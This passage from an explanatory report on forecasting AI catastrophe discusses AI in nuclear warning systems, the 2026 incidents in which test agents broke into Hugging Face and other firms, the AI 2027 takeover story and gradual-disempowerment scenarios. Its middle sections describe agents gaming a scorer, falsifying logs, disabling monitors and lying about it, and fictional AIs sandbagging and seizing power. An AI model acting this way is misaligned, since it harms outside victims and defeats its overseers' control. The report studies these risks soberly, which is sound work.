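Near misses are a poor substitute for a base rate because nobody knows how likely each one was to lead to a launch. Ten serious false alarms in 80 years would imply an average yearly risk of 1 in 800 if each had a 1 per cent chance of leading to a launch, and 1 in 80 if each had a 10 per cent chance.

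AI might have made the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov faced in 1983 more or less dangerous. Software that relied only on satellite data would have passed on the satellites' mistake faster, while software that compared the data with other sensors might have exposed it. Reducing false alarms could be a large benefit because real attacks are so rare that even an accurate system's alarms would mostly be false. Suppose the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, and a warning system catches every attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, they would come about every 270 years instead of every 27.

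AI advice can also change how leaders interpret an alarm. If an AI analysis persuaded them that the chance of an attack that day was one in a thousand, an alarm from the original system would seem 91 per cent likely to be real. If the analysis was wrong and the chance was still one in a million, about 99 per cent of such alarms would be false, and the leaders would have mistaken two errors for independent evidence of an attack.

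Faster analysis could give leaders more time to think or let them act sooner. Former American officials debate this in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, and whether AI could one day locate submarines at sea. A country that feared losing its submarines would have more reason to strike early. The forum post on Payne's study proposes an AI check that could stop or reduce an escalation but never start one. This would help against false alarms, but governments may well refuse it because an enemy who deceived the check could prevent them from retaliating.

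### What governments have promised

Jensen and colleagues report that all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In their test, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when advising the United States. Part of that difference may follow from real differences in doctrine.

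In November 2024, China publicly agreed with the United States on human control of nuclear weapons. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call this a valuable first step. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for exclusively human control over nuclear command systems. According to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution, and these states objected that its vague language could restrict military development.

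India told a UN committee in October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). In November, the Russian news site Pravda.Ru, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the United States, China and Russia were seeking an agreement on human control in talks around the APEC summit in Shenzhen.

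A promise that a human will make any decision to launch nuclear weapons doesn't restrict the use of AI to produce the warnings and recommendations that person receives. It doesn't cover the use of AI in conventional fighting either. Scharre and Depp say that AI in nuclear operations is a lower priority at the Pentagon, which has nevertheless used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its operations in Iran. A conventional strike planned with AI could frighten a nuclear-armed enemy into using its nuclear weapons. Governments also can't easily check one another's promises, because satellites can photograph missile silos but can't show what software is used to advise a president.

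## AI agents that break into outside systems on their own

In this scenario, someone gives an AI agent an ordinary task or a test, and the agent goes beyond its instructions, breaks into other computers or takes resources, and becomes hard to stop. Nobody orders the attack, unlike in the espionage cases, where people chose the targets and AI agents did much of the work.

METR described an early form of this in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). Three conditions would have to hold:

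- A capable model gets out of its developer's control because someone steals or publishes its weights, or because the model copies itself.
- Agents running on that model obtain money and computing power, and use them to run more copies.
- The copies hide or spread so well that the authorities can't shut them all down.

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses a later version, "rogue deployments", in which agents run without permission inside an AI company and never have to leave it. It suggests that agents might do this to get extra computing power, which helps because developers train models to be very aggressive about solving problems, or at least about appearing to have solved them.

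### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a piece of data. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they attribute about 95 per cent of the agents to a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol.

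Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be broken into through the intended flaw. The agents had worked out the data they were supposed to retrieve, but expected an automated scorer to check how they had got it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI wasn't using that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the data.

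Between 11 and 13 July, the agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace its credentials, but found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* adds that safeguards on commercial AI models hindered Hugging Face's investigation because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

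### Cases at other companies

Two other cases began with faulty test environments that gave models internet access. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* reports that Anthropic's Claude models entered the systems of three organisations between April and July 2026, and that one of Google's Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May. *Meta AI Agent Hacked Company During Security Test* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in August Meta was investigating how one of its models had hacked another company during a test.

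India's cybersecurity agency announced on 15 October that AI models under test had broken into Indian organisations and read confidential records. None of the victims had noticed. The AI companies reported every case themselves, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026). The agency didn't name the companies or the victims, so some of these cases may already have been public.

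Five days later, about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for administrators' passwords and confidential test records. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian blog post, says that the company Trajectory Labs had given the agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to give up. The company hadn't told them to hack anything or to pose as Epoch's staff, as some of them did. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this.

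OpenAI has also reported misbehaviour in ordinary work. On 3 October, an agent told not to send chat messages switched off safety alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, another removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer it hadn't. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* quotes the company as saying it has no "satisfying explanation" yet. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them.

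### How closely Hugging Face matches the scenario

| | Rogue replication | Hugging Face | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Obtain resources and run more copies | Pass a test | No |
| Persistence | Copies survive attempts to stop them | Agents handed on their work, but OpenAI's machines ran them | Partly |
| Damage | Potentially catastrophic | Stolen code and credentials, some rebuilt machines | No |
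| Human control | People can't shut the agents down | People shut them out, but late | Partly |

The agents showed little interest in their own survival. Some deliberately risked or ended their own runs to gather information for the others, and one asked a volunteer to accept "permadeath". Their goal was harmless, but they used a harmful method to pursue it. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part on ethical grounds, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already using the message board joined in.

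The group kept going longer than its individual agents did. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with more computing time left, which then gave assignments to hundreds of others. Agents also tested ways to falsify the records of their actions, and Wijk and colleagues found such tests in about 7 per cent of the records they examined. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people, but a technique that fools a scorer could also mislead human investigators.

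The Hugging Face incident did little damage compared with the catastrophes this report covers. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) sort loss-of-control events by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" costs less than about $1.4 billion and is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can stop it with difficulty. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. The incident was almost certainly a deviation, although the agents weren't especially easy to contain.

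People may not have stopped most of the attack. Many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July. The investigators suspect that some outside process killed them, but don't know which. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Inside OpenAI, agents kept compromising the company's systems until at least 19 July, when staff noticed suspicious activity. OpenAI took its first containment measures the next day.

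Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, counts this as a "significant" loss of control, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. He is right under the EU's definition, which covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report's definition also requires "no clear path to regaining control", which rules this event out because OpenAI regained control. The same event could therefore make a forecast of "loss of control by 2030" right or wrong, depending on the definition.

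### What a near miss can tell a forecaster

A near miss is grounds for both worry and reassurance, because something went wrong but didn't lead to disaster. If ten serious incidents had occurred without a catastrophe, the chance of any given incident escalating could still be as high as about 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even that limit assumes that the incidents were independent and that later agents will be no more dangerous than earlier ones.

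A forecaster can also ask how much an incident should change an existing estimate. Say that in June 2026 she thought there was a 5 per cent chance that AI agents acting without human orders would kill at least a million people by 2040. She needs to compare how likely the July incident was in a world heading for that disaster with how likely it was in a world that would avoid it. The ratio between the two is called the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule gives

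new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

A 5 per cent chance is the same as odds of 1 to 19. If the incident was twice as likely in a world heading for disaster as in one that is not, the odds become 2 to 19, a chance of 2/21, or about 9.5 per cent. If it was ten times as likely, the odds become 10 to 19, a chance of 10/29, or about 34 per cent.

The available evidence doesn't settle which ratio is right. But if a safe world had a 50 per cent chance of producing such an incident, the ratio can't be more than 2, because the chance in the other world can't exceed 100 per cent. A ratio of 10 requires the chance in a safe world to be 10 per cent or less. That seems low for an industry that was running huge hacking tests with some safeguards switched off, and the cases at other companies suggest that such break-ins weren't very hard to produce. This favours a lower ratio for the bare fact that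 agents broke into an outside company.

The details of the incident also affect how much a forecaster should update. If the way the agents organised themselves was four times as likely in a world heading for disaster as in one that was not, but such limited damage was only half as likely, given that they had organised themselves that way, the combined ratio would be 4 × 0.5 = 2. A forecaster who considers only the alarming details will update too far.

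She shouldn't double the odds again for every new incident reported either. Three independent incidents, each with a ratio of 2, would raise a probability of 5 per cent to about 30 per cent (8/27). But the 2026 incidents share causes, such as similar training, impossible tasks and insecure test environments. Once one case has shown that agents can get out of a test environment, a similar case adds much less evidence.

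### Evidence that could narrow the ratio

It would help to know how often models did similar things in training and whether they would have gone further, but the investigation did not cover either question or how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in an incident, search their training data for similar cases, and test what happens when developers remove parts of that data. The ratio would fall if attacks on outsiders turned out to be common in training but never went far, and would rise if they became more harmful as models became more capable.

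The investigators couldn't run the main model, their best source of evidence, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it as a sensible precaution. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though agents running on that model had joined the attack. They found no deception in its analysis but aren't confident that they would have noticed any.

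### A warning or a failed test

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that in her personal view the incident was "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI also called it a warning shot, according to AND Magazine's *Part 2*. On this reading, the motive doesn't matter much, because agents that will break into a company for a better score might also do so for a better financial result. More capable agents could do more damage before anyone noticed. Russell thinks such events could easily happen in financial markets.

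The other reading is that a badly isolated test went wrong and people dealt with it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) stresses that the models were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI argues in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had caught and contained the intrusion before it knew who was responsible.

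Many agent incidents are ordinary mistakes. Researchers at Texas A&M University built 108 tests from reported cases and reproduced the original harm in 96, according to HeadTopics' *本番DB削除、単位違いの送金……AIエージェントの“やらかし”108件の再現性をテスト*, a Japanese summary. Of the 108 tests, 62 involved no attacker, only everyday hazards such as a test environment that shared a database with the live product. Counting such cases as "rogue AI" would make the trend look worse than it is.

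Still, "found and contained" is too generous a description of what happened in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs. Agents had been leaving messages for one another since May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The October cases also count against this description, because those agents were doing ordinary coding work, not taking a hacking test.

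### Pauses, repairs and the next forecast

OpenAI had paused some of its tests before the attack. In early July, heavy use by the agents knocked out an internal software service, and staff found that agents had taken control of it. They replaced the service, fixed the known weakness and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. The repair had not changed what the agents were trying to do, and the next day they found another way out.

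The later pauses were broader. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped some of its training for two weeks in August. In September, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI was pausing other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after another agent had got round internet restrictions. A pause prevents incidents only in the work it covers and only while it lasts, so its longer-term effect depends on what the company changes before restarting. OpenAI's August plan included stronger isolation, monitoring of the models' reasoning, changes to training and a more centralised response to incidents. The two coding agents still interfered with monitoring in early October.

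These responses affect the forecast separately from the incident. Suppose the safeguards that companies added because of the incident remove a third of the remaining risk. The forecaster who had moved to 9.5 per cent should come down to about 6.3, still above her original 5, and the one who had moved to 34 per cent should come down to about 23. If the safeguards removed half the risk, the first forecaster would be at 4.8 per cent, slightly below where she started. An incident can therefore leave the world a little safer, but only if companies wouldn't have made the same changes anyway.

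The number of incidents reported next year will be a poor test of whether the repairs worked. As with espionage, better detection could raise the count even while the danger falls, and a low count could mean that companies did not disclose incidents. The public record depends heavily on companies' willingness to report, since none of the affected Indian organisations noticed the intruders. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators in future influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their report's conclusions.

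## AI 2027: a takeover story with dates

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on machines that OpenAI could switch off. *AI 2027* is a story about how people could lose the ability to switch AI systems off. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. It runs month by month from mid-2025 and has two endings, in one of which AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

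Lifland explained the purpose of AI 2027 in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode. People often said there would be "some sort of AI takeover" without working out what it would look like. A concrete story lets critics point to the step where they disagree.

### From automated coding to a vote

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, its Chinese rival DeepCent, and a series of AI models. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026, a model called Agent-1 lets the company improve its algorithms 50 per cent faster than it could without AI. In January 2027, Agent-2 triples the pace. The safety team finds that Agent-2 could probably survive and copy itself if it escaped, so OpenBrain keeps it in-house.

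China steals Agent-2's weights in February. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. In March, Agent-3 automates coding. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do as much work as 50,000 of the best human programmers would if they worked 30 times faster. Algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because programming was just one of the things holding research back.

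By September, Agent-4 does AI research better than any person, and OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress each week. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning that training has given it goals its developer didn't intend. Training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. It also rewarded honesty, but outside a few areas where answers are easy to check, it equally rewarded answers that only looked honest.

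The evidence against Agent-4 is suggestive. When researchers add random noise to its workings, it gets better at some safety research, as if it had been putting some effort into doing that work badly. Tools that read its internal activity often flag thoughts about deception and takeover, but they also raise false alarms. In October, someone leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times. A committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent only two months behind.

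### The two endings

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials and persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI tells Beijing the same about America. Both countries let AI run new industrial zones, which produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The next year, the two governments make peace and replace their AIs with a single one that is meant to serve both peoples but serves the two misaligned AIs that designed it. In mid-2030, when people are in the way of its expansion, it kills them with biological weapons.

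In *AI 2027*, people probably lose their last chance to stay in control in December 2027, two and a half years before the killing. During those years the economy booms, diseases disappear, and people ridicule those who warned about AI. The public couldn't tell from what they see whether the AI was loyal or waiting to take over. In the terms used for the July 2026 incident, two good years would have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so they should hardly change anyone's estimate of the danger.

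In the slowdown ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way, so humanity's survival depends on two members changing their minds. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate. Researchers then question isolated copies separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. The company shuts Agent-4down and builds a less capable model, Safer-1, which reasons in plain English that people can check. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, but the president protects OpenBrain's lead by giving it most of its American rivals' computing power. Later versions are aligned and superintelligent, and a small committee controls them.

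This ending also depends on luck. The alignment team has one chance to get the superintelligent model right and can't be sure it succeeded. Lifland told AXRP that the writers had tried for a while to produce a safer version, with enough time to solve the technical problems properly, but couldn't make the politics realistic. That difficulty reflects how they see the world, and other writers might have found the politics easier.

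### What the authors claimed

AI 2027 states its goal as predictive accuracy and says its writers hope the story won't come true. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It also calls the task impossible, comparing it to predicting how a world war in 2027 would go.

The authors chose 2027 for the title because they thought it the most likely single year for superhuman AI to arrive, but many readers took it as a prediction that it would arrive then. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20 per cent chance, more than any other year, with 10 per cent for all earlier years and 70 per cent for all later ones. Her most likely year would be 2027, but her median would be later. Kokotajlo's median was about 2027 when the team started writing and had moved later by the time they published. Lifland's median for an AI that could replace the best programmers was 2030.

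The authors were also more confident in some parts of the scenario than in others. They tried to choose the most likely answer to the large questions, such as whether AI would be misaligned and how far governments would get involved. For smaller details, they picked one possibility because a story needs specifics. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance to AIs having the goals they have in the story.

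### The models behind the dates

Two forecasts support the dates. The timelines forecast estimates when AI will be able to do all the coding of an AI company's best engineer, faster and more cheaply. It starts from METR's measure of time horizons, which is the length of software task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. If the growth kept speeding up, then by March 2027 AI could complete tasks that take people years, with 80 per cent reliability. The forecast then allows for the gap between METR's tidy tasks and real work.

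The takeoff forecast covers what happens next. For each milestone, it estimates how long people would take to reach it without AI's help, then divides that time by how much AI would speed up the work.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the race ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best programmer's work, faster and cheaply | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all intellectual work in AI research | August 2027 |
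| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best person | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | Every intellectual task, much better than the best person | December 2027 |

Dividing by the speed-up makes the result very sensitive to it. A step that would take people ten years takes about five months if AI makes research 25 times as fast, but two years if AI makes it only five times as fast. Nobody has seen a speed-up of 25, so the authors had to rely on judgement. They thought it plausible that the progress they placed in 2027 could happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

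### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the timelines forecast. Its main target was the accelerating version of the growth curve, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, all the later ones together can't take the total past

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

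The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon after 40 months, wherever it starts. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks of about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, requires 11 doublings. That takes 44 months if each doubling takes four months, and about 27 on the accelerating curve. If today's AI had a time horizon 16 times shorter, 15 doublings would be needed, which would delay the date by 16 months on the steady curve but only about four on the accelerating one. The accelerating forecast thus depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, and titotal argued that the authors had given little reason for choosing that shape.

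Later doublings could well be easier, because an AI that can reliably do a one-year project may need few new skills to do a two-year project. That is a reason to expect some acceleration, but it doesn't determine whether each doubling should take 10 per cent less time than the last or 2 per cent less.

titotal also pointed out that a widely shared graph of the predicted progress didn't match the model. Lifland replied in public. He conceded several errors but defended the use of rough models, since people have to plan around some estimate of when advanced AI will arrive. In July 2025, the authors added a note to the scenario stating that updates had moved the median back by a year and a half, with 2027 still a serious possibility. In December they replaced the graph, explaining that they had made a mistake in generating the original curve.

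The authors deserve credit for publishing enough detail for outsiders to find the faults, and for correcting them openly. But the month-by-month dates are much more precise than the models behind them. The July revision shifted the forecast by twice the nine months that the story allows between automated coding and superintelligence.

The test of AI 2027's forecasting model depended on one blogger working in their spare time. Sarma and colleagues recommend that outsiders routinely test influential forecasting models, as they already do with climate and economic models, and that the testers be independent of the organisations whose future is at stake.

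### What can be graded so far

"AI 2027" makes many checkable predictions for 2025 and 2026. In their notes, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors forecast that AI agents in mid-2025 would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. They also expected AI companies' revenues to triple over 2025, annual spending on data centres to double to $400 billion, and the leading company's value to reach $1 trillion. Their SWE-bench forecast was too high, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, scored 74.5 per cent by the company's own account.

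The authors later graded their predictions for 2025 and found that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. If everything in the story slowed to that pace from April 2025, automated coding would arrive around March 2028 instead of March 2027, and superintelligence around May 2029. These dates are rough because, in the story, faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, so a small early delay could grow. The delay could also shrink if this feedback turned out to be stronger than the authors assumed.

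A score of 65 per cent is respectable for a story that many people dismissed as science fiction, although the authors graded it themselves. Kokotajlo also had an earlier success with a 2021 scenario, in which he anticipated American controls on AI chip exports, training runs costing $100 million and models that reason step by step before answering. The authors say that scenario got many other things wrong. People also naturally hear more about a forecaster whose scenario did well than about the others who tried.

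These results provide little evidence about whether a takeover will happen. The race and slowdown endings share every event up to the vote in October 2027, so accurate predictions up to that day would support both equally. Someone who expected rapid progress and a good outcome could have made the same forecasts about coding tests and revenue.

The grades do bear on how soon the question might become urgent. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, or that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to rethink plans that assume a long wait.

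Evidence about the takeover itself would have to concern the AIs' goals and people's ability to correct them. The break-ins of 2026 are relevant because agents coordinated and tried to fool a scorer, as Agent-4's copies do, but the agents in the break-ins were trying to get a better test result. "AI 2027" says that its uncertainty grows sharply after 2026, and it compares forecasting the strategy of a system more capable than any person to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

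### The pull of a detailed story

If Lifland's figure for the AIs' goals is right, the exact plot of the race ending has at most a 10 or 20 per cent chance, even without counting the theft, the vote or the robots. If the goals had a 15 per cent chance and six other steps each had a 70 per cent chance, given the ones before, the whole plot would have a chance of 0.7⁶ × 0.15, or less than 2 per cent.

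Readers tend not to feel this. In a 1983 article, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Some 85 per cent chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy.

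Professional forecasters made the same kind of mistake. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 per cent. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and then the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend relations. Their average was 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high, even though a suspension after an invasion can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by supplying a reason for it.

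*AI 2027* gives a cause for each event in its story. China steals the model because it is losing the race, the theft narrows the gap, and the narrower gap makes the committee reluctant to stop. Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, and Lifland thinks this contributed a great deal to the scenario's success. If readers finish it more worried than before, some of the change may come from the good writing rather than from a new argument.

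But leaving out every unlikely detail would also mislead. Lifland gives the example of a very strange event with a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. A writer who always chose the most likely outcome would never include one, yet the chance of at least one over two years is 52 per cent (1 − 0.97²⁴). A realistic story therefore needs some surprises, though any particular one the writer picks will probably be wrong.

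### Many routes to the same ending

Defenders of the scenario usually say that its details are replaceable. If China never steals the model, it may catch up by itself. OpenBrain's lead could also be smaller from the start. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, starts from similar premises but gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind. Lifland considers the biological weapon just one possible means of takeover. Once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that run everything, he says, the outcome is "overdetermined". Multiplying the probabilities of the theft, the treaty and the weapon would therefore understate the risk of a takeover.

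This defence is right about some details but wrong about others, such as the way the AI reasons, which is hard to replace. From Agent-3 onwards, the story's models think in long strings of numbers that people can't read. AI 2027 acknowledges that if AI kept reasoning in mostly honest English, people would notice misalignment much more easily, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

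Other steps are common to every version. In any AI takeover, the systems must have goals that conflict with people's, and they must get enough power to act on them. If the first step has a 30 per cent chance and the second has a 40 per cent chance given the first, the total risk can't exceed 12 per cent, however many plots are possible. Suppose each plot has a 20 per cent chance of success once both steps have happened. One plot gives a total risk of 2.4 per cent. Five independent plots give about 8 per cent, because the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent.

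It therefore makes sense to drop the replaceable details and estimate how likely the shared steps are, as the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did when he multiplied the probabilities of a short list of conditions for a catastrophe. Sceptics can use the many-routes argument too, because each shared step may fail in several ways. Companies might find the misalignment early, governments might agree to stop, or the AI might make a bad mistake.

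Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that *AI 2027* lets one AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defences stay weak. One of his proposals was to give individuals AI systems that run on their own machines and are loyal to them. Kokotajlo answered in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that in the race ending "humanity never figures out how to make AIs loyal to anyone". He added that a method discovered in 2028 would come too late, and that OpenBrain's AI might sabotage the work. His answer holds within the story, but it moves the disagreement back to one of the shared steps, because how much better defences would help depends on how hard it is to make trustworthy AI, if anyone can make it at all.

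### A claim about the ending alone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further in separating the outcome from the route. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, also contains a takeover story, in which an AI called Sable escapes from the company that made it, gathers resources in secret and eventually causes a pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everybody will die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, but they don't claim that events will follow this story. They argue that some outcomes are easier to predict than the steps that lead to them. For example, anyone can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt, even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go.

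A prediction of catastrophe that doesn't specify a sequence of events avoids the conjunction problem, because there are no separate events whose probabilities must be multiplied together. But it is also harder to check. *AI 2027* made dated predictions, so critics could measure the error when it got the pace of progress wrong. A prediction with no date or intermediate steps can be shown to be false only after someone has built a superintelligence and people have survived it.

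We can predict that ice will melt because we have seen it happen many times and understand why. We can predict that a beginner will almost certainly lose to a chess champion for similar reasons, because there are records of many thousands of games and the two players want opposite results. Nobody has watched a superintelligence deal with people, so confidence about the outcome has to come from arguments that training will produce goals incompatible with human survival and that a superintelligence would overcome any resistance. These are the two shared steps described earlier, and Yudkowsky and Soares assign them a much higher probability than most forecasters do.

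## A slow loss of human influence

*AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* both describe a moment when an AI that people can no longer stop turns against them. Other writers describe a loss of control that nobody plans and that involves no attack or seizure of power. Companies, governments and individuals hand one decision after another to AI because it decides faster or costs less. Decades later, people still vote and own shares, but doing so has little effect on what happens.

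### Getting what we can measure

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an early version in *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019). He starts by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are hard to measure. A police force can easily check whether reported crime has fallen, but it is harder to tell whether it has prevented crime. Trial and error works well for easily measured goals, because people can try many strategies and keep whichever scores best. AI makes that search far more powerful, so society increasingly gets what it can measure.

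In the story, companies pursue profit, eventually mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces make people feel safe by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Investors grow richer on paper, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is changing the world. For a while, people notice these problems and choose better measures. Later the system becomes too complicated for them to fix, so they leave the repairs to AI, which also pursues something easy to measure.

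Christiano expects educated people to disagree about whether any of this is bad. In his scenario, many people really will be getting richer, and the loss of control will look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Some countries may slow down, but they will fall behind economically and militarily. He thinks people may never agree that things have gone wrong.

The second half of Christiano's post describes a less gradual catastrophe. Training may produce AI systems that seek influence and behave well only while it benefits them. During a war or a natural disaster, many of them fail at once and people can't recover. He also describes a bloodless version, in which generals give an order and their automated army ignores it. A forecaster could put a date on either event. But Christiano warns that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that shocks them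 into acting.

In an interview with AXRP (2021), he explained why people couldn't just take their power back later. Once they had delegated their work to 100 billion AI "employees", they would have no other way to get it done, and almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AIs, would oppose the change.

### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario driven by competition between companies. Some buy software that automates management, and the rest fall behind. The most automated companies form a "production web" and trade with each other so fast that they stop using banks, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Their goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can show in court that consumers have suffered. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people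 or just keeping them content.

In this story, people eventually agree that something has gone wrong, but by then they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves to keep up, but the ending is the same. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. The group keeps going if one person wanders off, no matter who is in front. If he is right, making one company's AI safe won't be enough, because the pressure on the other companies remains.

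In the third version, countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and boom, so stricter countries loosen theirs. Suppose there are ten countries, and any country that loosens its rules gains 2 per cent of its income, but the loss of oversight costs each of the ten, itself included, 0.5 per cent. Each country is then 1.5 per cent better off loosening its rules, whatever the others do. If all ten do so, each gains 2 per cent and loses 5, and ends up 3 per cent poorer.

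Countries sometimes escape harmful competition by agreeing on common rules, and Critch acknowledges that competition has sometimes raised standards. His argument gives good reason to expect pressure towards automation, but it doesn't show that attempts to resist it will fail.

### Why institutions need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence even if AI improves only in small steps. Institutions serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need their work and cooperation. AI could weaken both kinds of influence.

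Employers need workers and have to pay them. Workers spend their wages, so companies make things that workers want. If AI did most of the work, people who live on wages would have less bargaining power and less to spend, and companies could earn more of their income by selling to one another. People might also stop deciding where to invest, because AI would do it better.

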